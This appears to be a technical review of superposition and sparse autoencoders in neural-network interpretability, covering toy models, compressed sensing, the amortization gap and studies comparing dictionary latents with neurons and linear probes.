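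We read a feature back by multiplying the activations by the numbers in its row and adding the products. When only A is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The correct values are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the difference is called interference. Setting negative readings to zero removes two of the errors. Adding a small negative constant, called a bias, to every reading before that step removes the other two. For example, if every direction has a length of about 1.20 instead of 1 and the bias is about −0.45, the readings are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But the bias distorts weaker features. If A is present at strength 0.5, its reading is only 0.28.

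This works only while one feature is present. A and C together produce the same activations as B alone at strength 0.62, so the readout gives B and misses both A and C. No other readout could tell the two cases apart. Sparsity makes interference tolerable by making such cases rare. The table assumes that the five features occur independently.

| Chance that each feature is present | Inputs with one feature | Inputs with two or more | Share of non-empty inputs with two or more |
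|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 16 per cent | 81 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 33 per cent | 8 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent |

### When sharing pays

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list:

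x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, each column of W is one feature's direction, b is the bias, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimized the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. When the network had two dimensions and all five features were always present, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

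The tradeoff is easiest to calculate for two equally important features in one dimension. Let p be the chance that each is present, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can drop one feature and always output its average, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or the two features can share the dimension, stored as +1 and −1. The readout is perfect when only one is present, but the two partly cancel when both are, so the expected squared error is p²/3. Sharing has the lower error when p is below about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping, but when both features are always present, it is 0.33 for sharing and 0.08 for dropping.

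This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, each feature would also register as a negative amount of the other, sharing would give a loss of 2p/3, and dropping one feature would be better for every p. Elhage and colleagues show more generally that representing more features than dimensions never helps a purely linear network.

In these networks, no activation function acts on the two stored numbers themselves, so the pentagon could lie at any angle and the neurons' axes have no special role. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which had 40 neurons and had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. With dense features, each neuron represented one feature. With sparser features, some neurons still represented one feature, while others combined a main feature with several weaker ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly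 all involve its main feature, while its weaker ones would be mixed. Researchers have found this pattern in neurons in real models, including the Trump neuron in CLIP, although Cammarata would now describe many of them as having one job with related offshoots.

The toy results show that superposition can happen and under what conditions. They are weaker evidence that it explains the mixed neurons in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues built the features into the data, so they knew how many there were and how often each occurred, which nobody knows for a language model.

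Training can also produce mixed neurons without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next word. Language models are trained to minimise a loss, which is lower when they give the correct next word a higher probability. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model is certain of the next word in a quarter of cases and guesses among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

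Bricken and colleagues concluded from this argument and their own experiments that forcing a language model to use few neurons at a time would not give each neuron one meaning, so they applied dictionary learning to an ordinary model instead. But dictionary learning can't separate this kind of mixture either, because the neuron's output is the same for both of its features.

### Composition and superposition

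*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains how superposition relates to the older idea of distributed codes. It uses an example by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which on/off neurons represent four shapes in four colours. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs eight, with two active at a time. A dense code that gives each coloured shape its own arbitrary pattern needs four.

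Olah argues that the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes use different strategies, although all three codes look like points on a line from local to dense. The eight-neuron code relies on composition, describing an object by combining reusable features. The four-neuron code relies on superposition. None of its neurons picks out green, and often no weighted sum of them does either.

The strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns, and four on/off neurons have only 16. Features that can occur in any combination need a pattern for every combination, so four neurons can represent at most four such features. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 16 items. A network can mix the strategies if its features combine but only a few occur together, because the combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other features. In Thorpe's fourth code, for instance,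 neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square, so the direction A + B has a single meaning even though individual neurons have several.

Dictionary learning suits this mixed case. A network could not use superposition if every combination of features occurred. If no features combined, as in the pure dense code, the layer would have only a separate pattern for each object, and dictionary learning would find no reusable direction for green.

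### How many dimensions sparse features need

The pentagon can safely hold only one feature at a time, but larger layers can hold many at once. Compressed sensing gives the condition for recovering them. Let N be the number of features, K the largest number present in any input, and M the number of dimensions. Up to a constant factor, recovery is possible when

M > K log(N/K)

If 50 features are active out of a million, the right-hand side is 50 × ln(20,000), or about 500. It grows slowly with the total number of features if the number active stays the same, but quickly with the number active at once.

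| Features (N) | Active at once (K) | K log(N/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 495 |
| 10 million | 50 | 610 |
| 1 million | 500 | 3,800 |

Elhage and colleagues point out that this formula allows fewer features than it seems to. In practice, having more features would probably mean that more are active at once. If each feature keeps the same chance of being active, the number that fits grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If 50 in every million features are active at once, the formula allows about 2,000 features per dimension, however many dimensions there are.

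The condition also assumes that any small group of feature directions is close to perpendicular. Random directions in many dimensions usually are, since two of them typically overlap by only about 1/√M, or 0.045 for M = 500. But these small overlaps add up when 50 features are active.

Suppose that a million features have random directions in M dimensions and that 50 are present at strength 1. If we estimate the strength of an absent feature with one weighted sum, the estimate has noise of typical size √(50/M). In 500 dimensions the noise is 0.32, and a threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, would wrongly report more than 50,000 absent features as present. In 5,000 dimensions the noise is 0.1, and the same threshold would wrongly report fewer than one on average. A method that searches for the best explanation using all the features together needs far fewer dimensions than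 one that reads each feature separately.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the theory of this difference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If a single linear map is to recover every possible combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number active. With a sparse search, the width can grow in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. This matters for interpretability because a network's next layer reads the previous one mostly through weighted sums, so a sparse search might find features that the network itself cannot use.

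Compressed sensing also assumes that the feature directions are known. In a language model they are not, so dictionary learning has to find the directions and the activations together, which is harder.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers of weights. The encoder turns an activation vector x into latents f, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

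x̂ = W_d f + b

The constants b and c are learned biases. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is an atom, and each latent's activation says how much of its atom to add. Training minimizes

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over many activation vectors, with every atom held to length 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values, which here is simply the sum of the activations because none is negative. As in Olshausen and Field's algorithm, controlling the length of the atoms stops the autoencoder from escaping the penalty with longer atoms and smaller activations.

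The L1 penalty shrinks the activations it doesn't remove, as described earlier for absolute-value penalties. If one atom explains part of the input at strength 3 and overlaps with no other active atom, the best activation is 3 − λ/2. Two later designs avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but it fixes L0 at k, so simple and complicated inputs use the same number of latents. JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind researchers applied to autoencoders in 2024, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary with the input. Training penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

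| Rule | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1 |
| L1 with λ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for L1 assumes that the atoms don't overlap.

### Line by line with Olshausen and Field

Most parts of the autoencoder have a counterpart in the 1996 algorithm.

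| | Olshausen and Field | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Patches of 256 pixels | Activations of 512 neurons in a small language model |
| Number of atoms | 192 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Training examples | About 400,000 | 8 billion |
| Finding the code | Repeated steps, with competition between units | One weighted sum per latent, then a ReLU |
| Sign of activations | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
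| Sparsity penalty | log(1 + a²) and similar | Sum of the activations |
| Control on atom size | Length adjusted to equalize each unit's variance | Length fixed at 1 |
| What a unit of the code stands for | A neuron in V1 | A feature of the network under study |

The most important technical change is that sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each input, while an autoencoder learns one fixed rule that has to work for every input. Statisticians call learning such a rule amortized inference, because the work of learning it is spread over all later uses. The amortization gap is the difference between the codes the rule gives and the best possible ones.

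O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap cannot be zero for this kind of encoder when inputs may contain two or more active features and there are more features than dimensions. This holds even when compressed sensing guarantees that a better method would recover the features exactly. All the encoder's weighted sums are computed from the same M numbers, so they can vary in only M independent ways, however many latents there are.

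A single encoding step fails for the three atoms in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. As an input of length 1 turns from the first atom to the second, the correct activation of unit 2 rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the input turns to the third. For an input (x₁, x₂) in this range, the correct activation is the smaller of two weighted sums, 1.15x₂ and x₁ + 0.58x₂. An encoder that computes each activation from one weighted sum and a ReLU can match the rise or the fall, but not both.

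O'Neill and Klindt measured the effect on artificial data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three features active at a time. Because the true activations were known, they could train encoders to predict them. Encoders with an extra hidden layer did better than the standard design, and wider hidden layers did better still. Another remedy is to keep an autoencoder's learned dictionary but replace its encoder with a search for the best code for each input.

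Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger methods for two reasons. It can be trained on billions of examples, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the model cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder resembles the model's layers, so the features it recovers should be closer to those the model can access.

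That is a good reason if the aim is to learn what the next layer can use, but it does not justify trusting every zero activation. When a latent stays at zero for an input that contains its feature, the network may not represent the feature there, or the encoder may have missed it. A stronger search with the same dictionary would help distinguish these cases.

### From word vectors to language models

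Researchers first used sparse codes to interpret language by applying them to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from the words that occur near them. Klindt and colleagues trace this work to Brian Murphy and colleagues, who computed sparse, non-negative word vectors in 2012. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to several existing types of word vectors. In both cases, people found the sparse dimensions easier to interpret than the original ones.

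Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, explained why a word vector might be a mixture. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Under their model of how text arises, the vector for "tie" is close to a weighted sum of the vectors the two senses would have as separate words. Each sense is weighted by its share of the word's uses, so if 60 per cent of uses mean clothing, that sense gets a weight of 0.6. To test this, they merged 1,000 pairs of unrelated words into single made-up words and retrained the vectors. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between the made-up words' vectors and the predicted mixtures was 0.91 for one common kind of word vector and 0.72 for another.

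The senses of "tie" cannot be recovered from its vector alone, because a vector can be split into a sum in endlessly many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by decomposing all the word vectors at once into about 2,000 shared atoms, with only a few for each word. An atom for clothing then has to fit "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". They described the calculation as sparse coding and cited Olshausen and Field. Elhage and colleagues say this line of work contains the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of. This superposition is slightly different, however, because a word vector always contains all the word's senses, while a language model's activations change with the context.

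Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Bruno Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to context-dependent activations in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a Google language model, and found each code with an iterative search like the original method's. One atom represented "left" in the sense of departing. Its activation didn't distinguish this sense from others in the input layer, but separated them almost completely by layer 4. A simple classifier using only that activation identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained for the task. This is one atom and one word, but the comparison is fair because the dictionary was learned without the grammatical labels.

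In 2022, after *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture tried the simplest method available, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. They tested it on artificial activations generated from known feature directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely, which surprised them, since other directions might have reconstructed the data equally well. The penalty could vary almost tenfold, and the dictionary could be up to eight times larger than the true number of features, without much harm to recovery. When the penalty was too weak, though, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly, so low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee good recovery. They also tried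 a small language model, but the results differed enough from those on the artificial data that the researchers called for further experiments.

Two groups applied the method to language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with two small Pythia models. They used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken and colleagues used separate weights and studied a one-layer model in much more detail. Some of their latents stopped responding to anything during training, so they periodically reset these to fit activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Within a year, according to O'Neill and Klindt, researchers had trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

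### Three motives

Researchers often give three reasons together for wanting a sparse code of a network's activations, but each reason needs its own evidence.

The first reason is that selective units are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues say they want "a more monosemantic unit of analysis than the model's neurons themselves". Yun and colleagues wanted a tool to "open up these 'black boxes'". Olshausen and Field had a different aim and judged their atoms by how closely they matched cells in V1, not by whether a person could name them. To support this reason, researchers have to show that people can describe the latents and predict when they will respond.

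Another reason is the long-standing hypothesis that "many natural latent variables in the world are sparse", which Bricken and colleagues trace to Olshausen's work in 1997. Elhage and colleagues give examples: most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. These examples are convincing but hand-picked. The sentiment neuron, by contrast, responds to a feature that nearly every review contains. Counting how often the latents are active does not show whether the hypothesis is true, because the sparsity penalty lowers that number whether or not the network's features are sparse.

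The third reason is that sparsity makes it possible to recover the features. The Conjecture researchers thought that sparse coding "may offer a way to identify the underlying features used by networks", because only a few features are active at a time. Tests on data with known features support this mathematical claim, but the claim doesn't imply that the recovered features will be readable. The autoencoder recovered the features in Conjecture's artificial data even though they were random directions with no meaning.

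One of these reasons can therefore hold when another does not. A network could use sparse features that no person can understand. Elhage and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model of protein folding might discover an important chemical structure that nobody has thought of. Latents could also be easy to name even though the network does not use them, because the text that produced the activations is full of rare, nameable things. If some features are active for most inputs, the guarantee of recovery does not cover them, but many of the latents might still be interpretable.

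*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis, treats sparsity as "a common thread connecting biological brains and artificial intelligence". Bricken, also first author on *Towards Monosemanticity*, defines sparsity as only a small fraction of neurons being active. This definition fits the chapter on networks trained with added noise, where the neurons themselves became sparse and developed receptive fields like those in the visual system. In the chapter on language models, the sparse units are instead the latents of an autoencoder, which replace the neurons as the units of analysis.

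## Whether dictionary units are more selective than neurons

Training forces most of a sparse autoencoder's latents to stay silent on any given input, so counting active units will make latents look more selective than neurons on almost any data. It is more informative to test whether a person can describe what a unit responds to, and whether the description fits its weak responses as well as its strong ones. Researchers have used human judges, language models and, for images, a similarity formula for this test.

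### Spotting the odd word out

The oldest comparisons test word vectors using word intrusion. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) took the four words with the highest values on one dimension and added an intruder, a word with a low value on that dimension but a high value on another. In one set, "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", the intruder was "identity". If the top four words have something in common, a judge should be able to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed one time in five.

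Three judges saw 100 sets of words from ordinary word vectors and 100 from sparse versions, in which more than 90 per cent of the entries were zero. They found the intruder 57 per cent of the time with the ordinary vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. The lowest individual score on the sparse vectors (70 per cent) was higher than the highest on the ordinary ones (61 per cent).

The gain was larger for the sparse vectors that Brian Murphy and colleagues computed in 2012. Precision on the test rose from 46 to 92 per cent, according to Klindt and colleagues in their 2025 review. The two studies used different vectors and judges, so the gap between 71 and 92 per cent is weak evidence about which method is better. When *Word Equations* (2020) repeated the test on vectors made by Faruqui's method, judges found the intruder 77 per cent of the time.

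Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors. *SPINE* (2017) tested a random 300 of 1,000 dimensions, which gives a better picture of a typical dimension. Its vectors came from an early sparse autoencoder and, according to the 2025 review, were easier to interpret than Faruqui's.

However, the test uses only four words per dimension from a vocabulary of many thousands, so a dimension could pass if its top four words were all naval and the words just below them were unrelated. A dimension of a word vector is also a poor stand-in for a neuron, because no activation function acts on it separately.

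### A blind rating of neurons and latents

Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model with a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated both kinds of unit without being told which was which. To avoid judging a unit by its strongest responses alone, the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. Each score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the words the unit made more likely.

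The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The difference is large, but it rests on the judgments of one person, who had helped develop the method. He may also have been able to guess which units were latents from how rarely they were active. The team left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, about 11 per cent, because they were never or almost never active. The model was also tiny. Its layer of 512 neurons had to handle many languages, computer code and DNA sequences, so it may have mixed concepts more than a layer in a large model does. Cammarata's 2026 audits of much larger models found that most neurons had one main job.

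Bricken and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Claude as the judge, following the method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL. Claude described each unit and used the description to predict the unit's activations on 540 new tokens (words or pieces of words), some of them drawn from across the unit's activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same descriptions to pick out the tokens that a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The second result is the stronger one, because descriptions based on what activates a latent also predicted its effect on the output, which the autoencoder's training did not use.

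### Automated scores against other directions

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with four other sets of directions in the residual stream, the running total that each transformer layer reads and adds to. The other sets were the stream's own dimensions, random directions, principal components and independent components. They scored 150 units from each set by the same method, testing each unit's description on five passages that strongly activated the unit and five random ones.

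Latents did much better than every alternative in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers. Another possibility is that later units are best described by their effect on the output, which the labelling model was not given.

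The scores were not high in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The best was described as "the number '5'", with a note that it was also moderately active for personal names. Scores on random passages alone were much lower, as they had been for GPT-2 XL neurons, but latents still scored higher than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ten short passages will rarely include a strong response from a unit that seldom fires, which makes the random-only score unfair to sparse units.

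The latents were easier to interpret than the dimensions of the residual stream, but those dimensions were no easier to interpret than random directions, so the comparison is weak evidence against neurons. In dictionaries trained on actual neurons, many latents were still easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

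Second, dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The gain in readability therefore does not depend on having more latents than dimensions, which a dictionary needs in order to separate features in superposition.

The argument for dictionary learning starts from the claim that selective units are easy to name. This claim is rarely measured directly, but the same data include such a measurement. Across the directions tested, the automated score had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the skewness and the kurtosis of a unit's activations. More selective units were easier to describe on average, but selectivity poorly predicted how easy any particular unit was to describe.

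### Combinations of neurons in vision and in the brain

For images, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the judge with a formula. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of the five pictures that excited it most, as measured by a separate vision network. To check the similarity measure, they used it to repeat an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures that did and did not excite a neuron, then chose which of two new pictures would excite it. Agreement with people's choices reached an AUC of 0.71 in early layers and was lower in later ones. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) They therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 neurons.

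Of several methods tried for finding better directions, including principal and independent component analysis and a sparse autoencoder, k-means worked best. It sorts pictures into groups with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions had more coherent top pictures than single neurons did. They also beat the best autoencoder, averaging −0.0159 against −0.0188 on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. Adding two neurons together usually gave less coherent pictures than the better neuron alone, but some pairs gave more coherent ones. The neurons that were already easy to interpret gained least.

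The result carried over to recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex. In the responses of 449 recording sites to 1,379 pictures, k-means found directions for faces, keyboard keys and round objects, among others. Among 159 neurons in a face area, the directions also matched separate properties of faces better than single neurons did, although the researchers who recorded them had stressed how well the single neurons matched. In brain scans of eight people, directions that combined many voxels (small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons) transferred better between people and between sessions than single voxels did.

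The k-means result is good evidence that some combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons. It is weaker evidence for sparse coding, since k-means puts each picture in exactly one group, which is a local code. Averaging over many neurons also reduces recording noise, which alone could make a group's top pictures more alike. Noise cannot explain the result in the artificial network, but the same gap between groups and single neurons also appeared in untrained networks.

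### A latent for Arabic script

Many of these comparisons rely on a unit's strongest responses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, classes a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected examples that activate the unit. Labels rank higher if they predict the unit's activation on unseen inputs, and higher again if they survive counterexamples and distinguish the unit from similar ones.

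Bricken and colleagues' study of a latent for Arabic script comes closest to the strictest standard. They needed a way to recognise Arabic script without a human reader, so they built a proxy, a score that a computer can calculate for any piece of text:

score = log [P(text | Arabic script) / P(text)]

The score is high when the text is much more probable in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. It is easy to calculate because Arabic letters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. With this score, the team could check all of the latent's responses, not just the strongest few.

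Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent. That share rose from 25 per cent when the latent was barely active to 98 per cent when its activation was above 5. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have thought the latent perfectly selective, although three-quarters of its weakest responses were to something else. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the latent's direction may be slightly off, which would show up mainly in weak responses. They also argue that weak responses matter less, since in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation.

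The latent also missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different latent was active in exactly those places. Some Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the latent usually responded only to the second, and another latent responded to the first.

To test the latent's effect on the output, the team set it to zero while the model read a passage in Arabic script. The model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse. When they held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the new text was in Arabic script, matching the latent's label. No single neuron was equivalent to the latent. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and it had just one. The neuron whose activity followed the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English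 languages. At least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the latent's direction, and the three largest contributions were negative.

The team studied three other latents in the same way. The table gives the correlation between each latent's activation and its proxy.

| Latent | Correlation with proxy | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The proxy misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
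| Arabic script | 0.74 | The latent misses some prefixes and half-characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another latent responds to the first half of many characters |
| Base64, a way of writing data as text | 0.38 | The proxy also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent |

A low correlation can therefore come from a bad proxy as well as from a bad latent. All four latents were hand-picked because a computer can recognise their concepts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to write a proxy for something like text about fantasy games, so nobody can check most latents this thoroughly.

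### Why rare concepts need very quiet units

Most concepts that latents seem to represent are rare, which makes high precision difficult, as it did for the monarch unit in AlexNet. Suppose a concept appears on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and a latent is active for 90 per cent of those tokens and for 0.1 per cent of all the others. In a million tokens, the concept appears 1,000 times, and the latent is active for 900 of them. It is also active for 999 of the 999,000 other tokens. Its precision, the share of its activations that fall on the concept, is therefore 900 out of 1,899, or 47 per cent.

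The same latent would look excellent if the concept were common.

| Share of tokens with the concept | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 8 per cent |

"Specificity" has two different meanings. In statistics, it is the share of inputs without the concept on which a unit is inactive, which is 99.9 per cent in every row of the table. Bricken and colleagues use it to mean that the concept is usually present when the latent is active, which is precision. Sensitivity means recall in both fields, and here it is 90 per cent. If the Arabic latent were also active on 90 per cent of Arabic tokens, it would have to be inactive on about 99.97 per cent of non-Arabic tokens to reach its precision of 81 per cent.

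The common automated score does not show much of this. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of new passages that a language model correctly sorts into active and silent, using its own description of a latent. *Sparse Transformer* used ten active and ten silent passages.

If a judge that recognises the concept perfectly were given 20 single tokens, with the latent from the example active on ten of them, about 4.7 of the active tokens would contain the concept and almost none of the silent ones would. The judge would get about 14.7 of the 20 right, or 74 per cent, although most of the tokens on which the latent is active lack the concept.

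Low sensitivity has even less effect on the score. Suppose another latent responds to one in ten instances of the concept and to nothing else. All ten active tokens contain the concept. The missed instances make up only 0.09 per cent of all tokens, so the ten silent tokens almost certainly include none of them. The latent therefore scores close to 100 per cent even though it misses 90 per cent of the concept's instances.

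The choice of examples can raise scores further. *Sparse Transformer* sampled active passages in proportion to response strength, which favours the responses most likely to fit the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variance in automated scores. A latent's score from one study therefore can't be compared with a neuron's score from another.

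### Selective units that miss their concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports on a latent in Google's Gemma-2-9B that an automatic labeller described as responding to mentions of living rooms. The latent separated English text with the phrase "living room" from text without it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same text, the AUC fell to 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was more active for the English phrase than for any translation, and it did not respond to the French one.

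The latent is highly selective, but it responds mainly to an English phrase, while its label describes a kind of room. Its English responses are all consistent with the label. Testing only passages that activate the latent would not reveal the mismatch, because that test leaves out passages about this kind of room that fail to activate it.

A concept can also be divided among several latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active almost only for apostrophes but did not respond to many of them. A second latent responded to the apostrophe in phrases like "we'll", and a third to the one in "don't". Each is more precise for its own context than a general apostrophe unit would be, but less sensitive to apostrophes overall. In a variant of this problem, feature absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of a more general latent that should cover the same cases.

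A wrong label can also give a selective latent a low automated score. One latent distinguished places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Giving neurons a fairer comparison

Arora and colleagues traced part of the gap between latents and neurons to how earlier circuit studies represented neurons. Those studies compared latents with the layer's combined output, in which each number mixes many neurons.

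Arora and colleagues tested how few units a model needs to match a verb to its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do". They kept the most influential units, set the others to their average activation, and checked whether the model still made the right choice. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the mixed outputs. With a better method for estimating each unit's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the autoencoder latents no longer had any advantage.

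This experiment measures how many units a behaviour depends on, not how selective each unit is. A neuron can belong to a small circuit for verb agreement and still respond to many other things. So the result removes one reason to prefer latents, but it doesn't show that the neurons are as easy to label as latents.

Together, neurons account for everything a layer does, while a dictionary misses some of it. Scores for individual units don't capture this advantage of neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with a dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the reconstruction kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, whereas the neurons account for all of it, despite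 their poor blind ratings.

### Latents against linear probes

If latents correspond to concepts, they should help detect those concepts. Researchers usually detect a concept in a network with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights are learned from labelled examples. The probe uses all the neurons at once and is not designed to be selective or readable.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared dictionary latents with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They also applied five standard methods to the raw activations. They picked the best method for each task on validation data, as a practitioner would, then tested whether adding latents to the options improved the result on new data.

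With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without them. Latents also gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare, although a classifier that starts from meaningful units might be expected to need fewer examples. They did not beat an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. Sparser dictionaries, those with a lower L0, gave worse classifiers.

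An earlier study had reported a small advantage for latents when it used each latent's highest activation anywhere in a passage, not just at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and latents won 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. But the ordinary probes still used raw activations from the last token alone. When the researchers gave these probes a good way to combine tokens too, latents won 8.7 per cent of the time. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a later positive result for latents also used last-token baselines, but they do not attribute the whole disagreement to this because the studies differed in other ways.

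Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders, and partly as a result the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

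These results are stronger evidence against using latents as detectors than against the idea that latents match real features. A probe is trained on labels for the concept it has to detect, while an autoencoder is trained without any information about which concepts will be tested. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect set of the model's own features might give only a slight advantage over a probe. Their tasks also start with a known concept, whereas a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody thought to test.

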